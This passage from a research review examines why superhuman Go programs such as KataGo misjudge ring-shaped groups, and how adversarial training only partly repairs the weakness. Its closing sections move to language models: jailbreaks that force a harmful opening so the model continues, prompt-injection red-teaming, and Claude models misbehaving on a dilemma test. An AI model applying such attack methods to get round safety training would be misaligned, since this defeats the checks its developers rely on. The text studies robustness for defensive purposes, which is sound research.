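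Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. They recognised every losing move as a mistake when the victim had used no search, but 70% when it had used search, because the remaining errors were subtler. The players knew the correct move from the original board, and they ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, well above beginners. The check therefore gives more support to the claim that people can verify these mistakes than to the paper's claim that the mistakes are obvious to beginners.

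### A near neighbour with a strange history

Wang and colleagues object that the altered input is unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the current board, and the altered history implies that KataGo just chose a seemingly poor move. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign. This second objection shows that the attack has limited practical use, but it is irrelevant to why KataGo fails.

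The first point does bear on the cause, because it matters whether the altered board is really close to a familiar one. The stones differ from a position in a real game by at most two. The full input is also close. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, receives the last eight boards as 6,137 zeros and ones. Two extra moves shift this history by two moves, which changes about two entries for each board, or 16 in all. But strong players seldom waste a move inside settled territory while the game is undecided, so self-play probably produced few histories of this kind. The input is therefore close to a familiar one but of an unfamiliar type.

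Lan and colleagues found that the programs relied too heavily on the last move. In their example, KataGo's network found the right move even without search if the history showed one of White's real moves as the latest. Averaging the network's outputs for the actual history and a reordered one cut the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58% and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. History therefore seems to matter, but the averaging may have helped only by smoothing out the network's errors. The reordered history also still included the wasted moves.

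The number of boards the team had to search is more informative. The attack on KataGo's network tried about 128,000 boards per game before finding a losing move or giving up, and it succeeded in 92% of games, so roughly one altered board in 140,000 produced a losing move. This rate is approximate because the search started at the end of each game and stopped at its first success. Nearly all of these boards had a similarly odd history but did not produce a losing move. If unfamiliar histories were enough to cause the failure, it would have been far more common. For CGI, one of the other programs, the search needed only about 40 boards to make the network misjudge the winner, which suggests a much broader fault.

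Researchers could test this directly by varying the board and the history separately. For each successful attack, they could keep the altered board but present the added stones as old moves, followed by the real game's most recent moves. They could also keep the original board and reorder its history so that a pointless move came last. If KataGo failed only in the first case, the added stones would be responsible, and if it failed only in the second, the history would be. Researchers could then try many other meaningless stones in the same position. If KataGo failed with most of them, that would favour limited coverage over local sensitivity.

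### Does resistance to one attack carry over to the other?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains agents to resist small perturbations and then trains new adversarial policies against those agents. The reverse test, applying perturbation attacks to agents retrained against adversarial opponents, also seems to be unpublished.

The closest papers use similar tools to study perturbed inputs and adversarial opponents, but they do not connect the results. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) uses one attack method both to perturb the victim's input in single-agent tasks and to control an opponent in two-player games. This does not show whether a defence against one attack also works against the other. *ROMAX* (2021) trains agents for multi-agent games using convex relaxation, a technique for bounding a network's outputs that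 Zhang and colleagues also use. In a chasing game, prey trained with ROMAX did better against disruptive opponents than prey trained by other methods. But the paper compares methods of training agents to play with other agents, so it does not isolate the effect of resisting small input changes.

The protection may not carry over fully, because Zhang and colleagues' penalty keeps an agent's action stable only within a small neighbourhood of each state, and an opponent lying on the ground differs from a standing one by far more than that. The penalty might still help if the opponent wins by making slight movements that the victim overreacts to.

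The runner in You Shall Not Pass would be a good test of the two explanations. Researchers could train it to ignore small changes in the 24 numbers that describe the blocker's joints, then train many new blockers against it, varying the settings as Andam and colleagues did. If the new blockers rarely won without touching the runner, sensitivity to small movements would be the likely cause of the original failure. If they still won that way as often as before, the cause would more likely be the unfamiliar postures.

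## Why do superhuman Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups?

The adversarial policy beat KataGo by leading it to join its stones into a large closed loop, which researchers call a cyclic group, and then capturing the whole loop. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

### How the adversary found the weakness

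Wang and colleagues trained a new network from random weights to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

In self-play, a program's tree search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The team changed the adversary's search to predict KataGo's replies with KataGo's network instead. The adversary could therefore find moves that a sensible player would punish but KataGo would not. It learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. A network with random weights loses almost every game to a strong program, so the team first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo, moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved, and finally raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

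The team had already patched KataGo against their earlier adversary, which won by getting it to pass too early. The new adversary found the ring exploit gradually. About 40% of the way through its training, it was beating KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. By the halfway point the adversary was mostly attacking rings, and near the end it learned to set up captures that KataGo would have had to anticipate earlier. KataGo's network therefore has some trouble with large groups in general, but only the ring attack went on to beat KataGo with search.

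Training the adversary used 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the team's estimate for KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 10% because its estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher. The adversary's network had about 1 million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

### How one game was lost

In the closely analysed game that turned at move 189, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

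1. At move 20, the adversary started building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. Elsewhere it played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
2. From move 74, it used the "dead" stones to begin an encirclement. KataGo's stones wrapped around them and joined up on the far side, forming a ring.
3. Over more than a hundred moves, the adversary closed in on the ring from outside, so that KataGo's stones lay between two sets of enemy stones.
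4. KataGo missed its last chance to save the ring, and the adversary's next move made the capture unavoidable.
5. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way back.

People find this trap easy to escape. The stones inside the ring usually have few liberties, so the defender can capture them before the ring runs out of liberties.

The attack tends to succeed or fail by a wide margin. *Cyclic attack*, the team's page of game records, includes ten games in which a patched KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

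### Why looking ahead helps so little

The table shows how often the adversary beat the unpatched KataGo at different levels of search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The sample was only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. At that setting, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

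Searching 50 visits prevented many of KataGo's errors in positions with meaningless added stones. With a ring-shaped group, however, the network makes the same mistake in position after position until the capture is close, so the search has to follow the right line almost to the capture while the network keeps directing it to other parts of the board.

To measure how much search KataGo needed to find a winning move, the team's Go expert took ten games it had lost to an earlier version of the adversary at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

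The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in games with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it would have failed to predict many of these opponents' moves.

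David Wu, who created KataGo, tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on ring positions by hand and found that all three misjudged the rings badly. The adversary's low win rates against other programs therefore do not show that those programs understand rings better than KataGo does. Wu suggested that the adversary did worse against them mainly because it had trained only against KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they were running at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used rings to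 beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

Pelrine's success is strong evidence that the program misjudges many similar positions, not just isolated ones. A person could not calculate a pattern of stones tuned to the exact weights of a network. Pelrine's plan was simply to place a group for the program to surround, encircle the resulting ring, and keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. If the program made errors only in isolated positions and judged similar ones correctly, such a loose plan would rarely reach an error.

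### Counting the same liberty twice

Wu's explanation, given in a 2023 online discussion, starts from the design of KataGo's convolutional network. In each layer, every point on the board combines information from itself and the eight points around it. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers, which Wu compares to "a game of telephone".

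An easy way to measure a group's strength under this constraint is to pass running totals of liberties along its stones. For example, a stone with one liberty of its own that receives a total of three from the east passes four to the west. A second set of totals travels from west to east. Each stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the totals arriving from each side.

Suppose an open chain of 20 stones has 4 liberties, and each liberty touches only one stone. The totals stop growing once they have passed along the whole chain, because there are no more stones beyond the ends. The final total at every stone is 4, which is correct.

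Now arrange 20 stones with 4 liberties as the outline of a 6 × 6 square. This ring has no end stones, so the totals keep circulating. After 40 steps, each has gone round twice and picked up every liberty on each lap:

2 directions × 2 laps × 4 liberties = 16

The estimate at a stone with no liberties of its own is therefore 16, when the group has only 4. If the surrounding stones have 8 liberties, the ring will lose a race in which each side fills the other's liberties, but the inflated count makes the race look like an easy win for the ring. Even when the ring is down to its last liberty, the estimate is still 4. This would fit how late KataGo's confidence collapses, although a trained network is unlikely to count liberties this neatly.

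Wu, writing on a Go forum as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, described the same error as walking along a group in every direction and counting liberties or eyes until the group ends. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a routine to explore a network of points but forget to record which points it has visited. The routine works on tree-like networks but fails on loops. Keeping that record takes extra memory, so the faulty version is simpler, and Wu suspects that it is also easier for a neural network to learn.

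Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings occur in practically every game.

A literal miscount of liberties is probably not the full explanation. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's network receives liberty counts as input from a hand-written algorithm. The network also has global pooling, which combines information from the whole board. But a liberty count describes only the present position, and the network must also estimate whether the group will survive the coming fight. Double counting could distort that estimate even if the input is correct. Wu gave a probability of over 70% that the main reasons are the network's design and the scarcity of rings, but allowed that the details might be wrong.

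### How rare are large rings?

Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. A method that fails only on such rings therefore works in almost every game. Even when it miscounts, the ring is often safe anyway, so the error doesn't affect the result and training doesn't correct it.

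Nobody seems to have published a count of how often rings appear in KataGo's self-play games, although the records are public and a program could search them. KataGo's judgement of rings changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its training games began from ring positions. Wu took this as indirect evidence that rings had naturally occurred in a much smaller share of games. The inference is reasonable but imprecise, because the added games started with a ring already on the board, often in a critical fight, so KataGo probably learned more from each of them than from an average game with a ring.

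Tseng and colleagues report that the KataGo network in the original attack had trained on about 2.9 billion recorded positions. At Wu's upper limit of 0.1%, up to about 2.9 million of them would have come from games with a large ring, though in many of these the ring would not yet have closed. KataGo's training data therefore probably included many such rings. If Wu is right, there were still too few for training to favor a more complicated method over a simpler one that was nearly always correct.

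### Breaking the ring

If the ring itself causes the error, programs should judge the group correctly once the ring is broken, even if everything else that matters stays the same. Wu reports that they do so across many positions. In Wu's illustration, programs misjudge a group that surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself. They have no trouble with two similar positions where the enemy stones are still surrounded but the group around them doesn't form a closed loop. It makes no difference whether most of the group's liberties lie outside it or between it and the enemy stones inside.

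Wang and colleagues built pairs of boards to compare a closed ring with a broken one more exactly:

- **An artificial position.** They swapped the colours of two adjacent stones. The score, the liberties, the best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same.
- **A position from a real game.** They changed the colour of one stone. The score changed by at most a point, which did not affect who was winning.
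- **A ring that was safe.** They moved one stone by one space, which left the ring open but still possible to close.
- **A control.** They moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, which affected neither the ring nor the state of the game.

In the first two pairs the ring was doomed, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the closed and broken rings very differently.

By definition, this counts as local sensitivity, but a good program has to take account of the stone that closes a ring. In some positions, that stone makes a group safe by turning "false" eyes, which the opponent could otherwise destroy, into real ones. KataGo mistakenly treats a doomed ring as safe too.

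The ring exploit often still works when the attacker varies the ring's size, location and liberties and the stones elsewhere, whereas the panda attack requires precise control of the whole input. The failures fill a region of board positions that a Go player can describe without mentioning the program's errors, as the coverage explanation predicts. Comparing two boards on either side of that region's edge will suggest local sensitivity, however large the region is.

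Pelrine found that KataGo also misjudged some rings with one stone missing. KataGo may treat stones as connected when the opponent seems unable to separate them. This is sensible in ordinary play, but it would let a running total cross the gap.

The evidence is also limited because researchers chose the pairs by hand, and nobody seems to have measured how often KataGo fails on a random sample of ring positions. KataGo's wins against the adversary do not show sound judgement. Pelrine examined ten of these wins and found a complete or nearly complete ring in each. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out, mostly with moves it might have played anyway to tidy up a game it was winning.

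### A network that sees the whole board

All the programs known to be vulnerable in 2023 probably used convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer instead. It divides the board into small patches, and each layer can pass information directly between any two patches without relaying it through neighbouring points. The team trained the transformer entirely on self-play games. At 65,536 visits per move it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals.

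The vision transformer was still vulnerable to rings. Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one game described on the team's page *Vision transformer*, the transformer captured the stones inside the ring, which would normally save the ring. The adversary played back into the empty space, formed a new group there and captured the ring 80 moves later. Pelrine also beat the transformer, and found this easier than repeating the team's newer attacks on KataGo.

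This attack was much less compute-efficient than the one on KataGo. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer, but the adversary's training in total used almost five times as much compute as the transformer's.

The transformer still lost often on a 13 × 13 board, where a ring should be easier to follow, which suggests that having only 16 layers may not have been its only problem. The team also constructed an 11 × 11 position in which Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With the ring intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered the estimate to 6.5%.

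As a control, the team trained a small convolutional network in the same way. Both networks became more vulnerable as they got stronger, though the convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower level of play. This may be because stronger networks lose some accidental protection. Wang and colleagues had noticed that an early version of KataGo made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save groups it had misjudged.

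Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks do not cause the weakness. Their experiment does show that it can arise without one, which undermines the part of Wu's account that depends on passing information between neighbours. But Wu had declined to predict what a transformer would do, and the experiment does not undermine the rest of the account. A transformer must still learn which stones belong to the same group and avoid counting a liberty twice. If large rings are rare in its training data, training will do little to favour a method that handles them.

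The network's design may still affect how severe the weakness is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One network used only convolutional blocks, and the other used transformer blocks for three of the ten. Each then played the ring adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed network.

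However, the mixed network had not really learned to judge rings. The team also had each network predict who would own the stones, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the average squared error. Predicting 0, or "undecided", for every stone would have given an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong, while the mixed network's was 1.07, slightly worse than predicting 0 every time. The adversary had also not trained against either network, and further training might have raised its win rate against both.

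A shortage of examples explains the failures on rings better than anything peculiar to self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspected was the cause. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network also failed on rings, even though it learned from human games, where large rings are rare too.

AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo released its own transformer networks in 2026. Nobody seems to have published tests of how they handle rings. A good result would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's training has included ring positions since December 2022.

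### Looking for the count inside the network

Nobody has yet found the double count in a network's calculations. Wang and colleagues came closest by comparing KataGo's internal activity on their paired boards. Each layer contains 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the closed and broken rings, and no earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe and absent in the control. A version of KataGo retrained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels.

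These channels may reflect the error without causing it. They differed across the whole board, not just along the ring, and their sign depended on whose turn it was. An overall judgement of who is winning would behave like that, whereas a liberty count should be concentrated on the group. The original and retrained versions also began to diverge clearly around layers 16 to 22, before layer 26. To show that the channels cause the error, researchers would have to change the channels' values on a ring position and see whether KataGo's judgement improved.

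Later work has not settled the question. In the same online discussion as Wu, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, called the ring exploit an obvious problem for this kind of analysis but said that a group working on liberty counting had made little progress. Ju and colleagues mapped which parts of the board their mixed network drew on. In a game with a ring, one map highlighted the white stones that would survive to the end. But they chose which maps to present, and these maps do not show how the network counts.

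Researchers could test Wu's account without tracing every calculation by building rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties and checking whether KataGo overrates the longer ones less. If Wu is right, it should, because in a network with a fixed number of layers, a running total completes fewer laps of a longer ring. In the example above, a ring of 40 stones with 4 liberties would get an estimate of 8 instead of 16. If length made no difference, the circulating count would probably be the wrong explanation, but the scarcity of rings in training could still explain the errors.

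## Does adding the missing situations to training remove the failure?

Since December 2022, researchers have repeatedly trained KataGo on more rings, which should fix its misjudgment of them if the cause is that its training contained too few. Each attempt largely stopped the attack it targeted, but a newly trained adversary then found another way to win, nearly always with a ring.

### KataGo's own repair

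Wu (lightvector) wrote out a set of positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and KataGo's public training run began 0.08% of its self-play games from them. When Go players online found other ring positions that fooled the program, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. In this method, called positional adversarial training, KataGo plays both sides, so it has to learn both to attack a ring and to save one. The adversary takes no part in the training, but it had made such positions much easier to generate, as Wu noted when the experiment began.

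The original adversary's win rate fell sharply after several hundred million training steps, and Tseng and colleagues report that the repaired program never lost to it. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against a repaired network from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks.

| KataGo network | Time spent training on rings | New attack training (GPU-days) | Adversary's total compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
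|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | Not reported |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | Not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

The total compute includes training the earlier adversaries that each new one started from. For the attack on the May 2024 network, the new training alone used 0.7% as much compute as KataGo's training.

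Each win rate depends on how good an attack the search happened to find, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not show that KataGo was getting worse at rings. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained against the December 2023 network itself. The May 2024 adversary steered KataGo into larger, oblong rings. A human expert repeated this attack by hand against the December 2023 network, so that network still misjudged a broad set of ring positions after a year of training on them.

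Tseng and colleagues also found an exploit that did not involve rings. Go's "superko" rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The adversary set up positions in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, in a line of play that relied on capturing one stone in return. The superko rule blocked that return capture, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. This "gift" adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training the network.

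KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, but Wu found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. Wu thinks the network learned that the shape is harmless because the shape is fairly common in ordinary games and the rule almost never affects it there.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the latest ring adversary to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The fix for ring attacks failed against a newly trained adversary, as the table shows. Nobody seems to have published a new search for gift attacks on the repaired network, so the evidence that it resists them comes from games against one old adversary.

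### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repair used few ring games, and people chose the starting positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a heavier version, iterated adversarial training, in which the victim plays against the adversary itself. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim on a mixture of games, 18% of them against the latest adversary and 82% against itself, until its win rate against that adversary stops rising.
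2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary until it beats the new victim or the compute allotted to the round runs out.

In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. With very little search, it still lost often. Training the adversaries took far longer than training the victim to defend against them.

| Round | Repairing the victim (GPU-days) | Training the next attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the victim used during attack training |
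|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In total, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the repairs. The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary, including all the earlier rounds, took about 33% as much compute as training the victim network. The share is 26% if the victim's total also includes the compute for the first eight adversaries, which the repairs needed.

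An attacker may not start from the adversaries used in the repair, so the team also trained two adversaries separately. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. It still learned a ring attack and won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, with 5% of the victim's compute. At 4,096 visits it won 4%. The other started from the finished original adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

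The repairs therefore gave partial protection. The original adversary had quickly progressed from beating weak settings of KataGo to beating strong ones, whereas both new adversaries stopped improving before they could beat the final victim when it used more search. The ninth adversary's results show that winning attacks existed at high search, but these two training runs did not find them.

The repaired victim also became a weaker Go player. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired June 2022 network beat it in 66% of games. The ring games may not be the only reason, because the team also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple.

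### Why do new ring attacks keep working?

Wu thinks that training still covers too few kinds of ring. In an online discussion of these results, Wu listed some of the ways in which fights over rings differ. The ring can be larger or smaller. It can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be dead, alive or undecided. Each group can have few or many liberties, and there may be a second ring inside the first. Suppose there are ten such features, seven with three possible values and three with two. The number of combinations is

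3^7 × 2^3 = 17,496

before counting where on the board the fight takes place. Ordinary capturing races vary as much, but self-play produces them constantly, and what the network learns from them does not seem to carry over well enough to rings. An adversary has no reason to explore the combinations once it finds one that wins. Nine rounds of training could therefore show the victim millions of positions from games against adversaries and still cover only a few kinds of ring.

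Tseng and colleagues put more weight on what the network fails to represent. A person would see the nine adversaries' attacks as the same trick, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the rest. The later adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but capturing the inside group usually remained an easy defense. The victim had plenty of examples in which the ring decided the game, but it didn't learn the general rule and may instead have learned a list of exceptions, such as being careful when the enemy group inside has a certain shape.

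A third possibility is that each repair replaces some errors with others. Training would correct the victim's judgement of the rings it sees, but make it misjudge some similar rings that it used to judge correctly. This would resemble Korkmaz's finding that training Atari agents against one kind of small input change left them sensitive to others.

These readings differ in what they predict about the cost of successive attacks:

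- If coverage is too thin, attacks should get more expensive as training uses up the kinds of ring that are easiest to exploit. The increase should be small when training adds few rings or very similar ones.
- If the network cannot readily represent the right rule, the cost should stay roughly level, because there will always be a ring that the list of exceptions leaves out.
- If repairs move a boundary, the next attack should stay cheap, since a slight change to the last one should be enough. The new attack should also do worse against earlier victims, which did not yet have the new weakness.

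The last prediction does not fit the results. Adversaries generally beat all the earlier victims as well as the one they trained against, and the ninth beat every victim in the series even at 4,096 visits. The weaknesses it exploited therefore seem to have been present from the start. Old attacks did not start working again either, but that is weaker evidence, because games from every earlier round stayed in the victim's training data. The boundary may still have moved somewhat, since an adversary might beat an older victim through a different weakness from the one it trained on.

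The amount of compute needed to train new attacks is harder to interpret. It did not rise in KataGo's own training run, where rings made up a few tenths of a percent of games, and the last attack took by far the least. It did rise in the nine-round experiment, where 18% of games were against an adversary. The first attack there took 238 GPU-days and trained against victims using up to 1,024 visits, while the fifth took 862 GPU-days and reached only 32 visits. This difference favours Wu's reading, because attacks took more compute where the victim had trained much more on rings.

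But the evidence that later rounds need more compute is weak. The team thinks the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked, so the large amount of compute used in some rounds may be bad luck. The fourth round's figure includes about 420 GPU-days that the team later thought it could have avoided. At low search, there was no sign that the compute needed was rising. One of the separately trained adversaries was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unrepaired network.

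Another way to test whether representation matters is to change the network while keeping the data fixed. Ju and colleagues did this, and their mixed network lost to the ring adversary much less often than the convolutional one, although it had not really learned to judge rings. The same change raised accuracy on ladders, in which a chase zigzags across the board, from 59% to 80%. A network's design therefore affects how much it learns from a given set of games.

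Representation and coverage may be compatible explanations here. Wu reported that, after the first repair, some kinds of ring were harder for KataGo to learn than others. When the general rule is harder for a network to learn, the network will need more varied examples. A useful experiment would keep the number of ring games fixed and vary how many kinds of ring they contain, but nobody seems to have published one.

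### Broadening training without knowing the exploit

All these repairs began with an attack that someone had already found. A developer would prefer a training method that finds the weakness first. One such method is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which builds up a population of opponents:

1. Keep a list of policies for each player.
2. Play the listed policies against each other and put the results in a table.
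3. Work out the equilibrium of that table, which is usually a mixture of policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy to beat the other player's mixture, and add it to the list.
5. Repeat until the new policies no longer do better than the old ones.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists start with only rock. The best reply is paper, so each list now holds rock and paper, and the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The best reply to paper is scissors. Once each list holds all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. An agent that trained only against its latest opponent would switch to rock next and repeat the cycle.

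Step 4 resembles the search that found the ring exploit, so PSRO should be able to find such exploits and train against them. The obstacle is the compute required. The nine attacks in the iterated experiment took an average of 568 GPU-days each. A hundred would take about 57,000, more than the estimated 41,511 for all of KataGo's training up to May 2024. A hundred opponents might also be too few if there are thousands of kinds of ring.

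Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO for Go but did not test it. They also suggest DeepNash, which learned to approximate an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. Ding's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), studies PSRO's forerunner, double oracle, in games small enough to list every state in a table. It also develops methods that train an exploiter alongside the main agent.

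Other methods search directly for situations in which a trained agent does badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which does this without training an adversary or using the agent's gradients. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the worst case it finds of each kind instead of only the worst one overall. That would address Wu's complaint that an adversary settles on one kind of ring, if someone chose features that distinguish the kinds. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses opponents and environments together during training, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments.

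Starting self-play from varied positions takes fewer resources. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* came from several months of self-play on small boards, starting from a large and diverse collection of positions. It is much stronger on 9 × 9 boards than KataGo's main networks. But this result concerns ordinary playing strength, and a program can get stronger without getting harder to exploit.

In 2026, Lanier and colleagues started self-play from recorded states, and exploitability fell, though only in small test games. They found that agents trained this way can form false beliefs about hidden information, and they reduced this problem by telling the agent whether each training game had begun from a recorded state. The problem would not arise in Go, where both players see the whole board. A bigger problem for Go is that the method can only add situations that the records contain, and ordinary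 game records would add very few large rings.

In the forum thread where lightvector described the first repair, another user suggested training KataGo on a board whose opposite edges join, where groups that loop back on themselves are more common. This would give KataGo examples of such groups without copying anybody's attack. Nobody seems to have tried it as a repair.

Lim and Soh trained a robot alongside a human who roamed more widely, and the result is encouraging for broader training. But the robot's success may also depend on its having been tested against old adversaries. By that kind of test, the ring exploit in Go would have seemed fixed in 2023.

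### How resistant is KataGo now?

No published attack seems to have targeted a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. The KataGo training site lists larger networks released from May 2024 onwards, and in April 2026 the project began using a new, much stronger network for self-play. By July 2026 the run had produced over 95 million training games and was adding about 133,000 a week. If 0.3% of those new games still start from ring positions, KataGo gets about 400 such games a week.

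The site's strength ratings cannot show whether this is enough, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which deliberately builds the kind of trap the adversaries use.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin planned to avoid fights and hold secure territory, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. We can learn little about the ring attack from this result, because the attack depends on a fight.

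In August the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be very weak players, even after giving the program nine stones. That sounds like the ring attack, which Pelrine used to win with the same handicap in 2023. But 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports the remark, gives no game records and names no current version of any program.

The evidence shows at most that KataGo remained exploitable in May 2024, after 17 months of training on rings. A few hundred GPU-days of attack training might show whether it is still exploitable in late 2026.

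### The same repair in language models

Developers of language models have also tried to remove failures by adding the missing situations to training. In an early example, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly affected the first few words of a chat model's answers. The models had learned to begin with a refusal. If an attacker got a model to start a harmful answer, it tended to continue, because its training had included almost no examples of how to recover. Pomerleau's van had a very similar gap, with no examples of how to return to the middle of the road. The researchers added examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and attacks that forced a harmful beginning then succeeded much less often.

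That repair, like Wu's, started from a known weakness. More recent work trains an attacker and a defender together, so the attacker keeps supplying new situations. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested the resulting defender against attacks that adapt to the model they face. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | After joint training |
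|---|---|---|
| First method that writes readable prompts | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| Second method that writes readable prompts | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| Method that need not write readable text | 61.6% | 25.3% |
| The attacker from the joint training | 55.6% | 11.3% |

Training did not use the first three methods, so the protection extended to new attacks. The defence was weakest against the method least like the readable prompts it was mainly designed to stop. A competing defence did slightly better against that method, at 23.4%, but much worse against the other three.

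*GPT-Red* (2026) applies the idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material a model is working with. The defending models became steadily more resistant on tests not used in training as training went on, and training against learned attackers produced the most resistant defenders. But the attackers tended to converge on a narrow class of strategies, just as the Go adversaries each converged on one kind of ring. Some attacks that worked on one defender failed on another, so a model's resistance to an attacker trained against a different model is weak evidence that it is safe.

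Which examples are added can matter more than how closely they resemble the failure. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the models to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a situation quite unlike the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

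## Can one exploit involve both causes, or neither?

Limited training coverage and local sensitivity could contribute to the same exploit in three ways:

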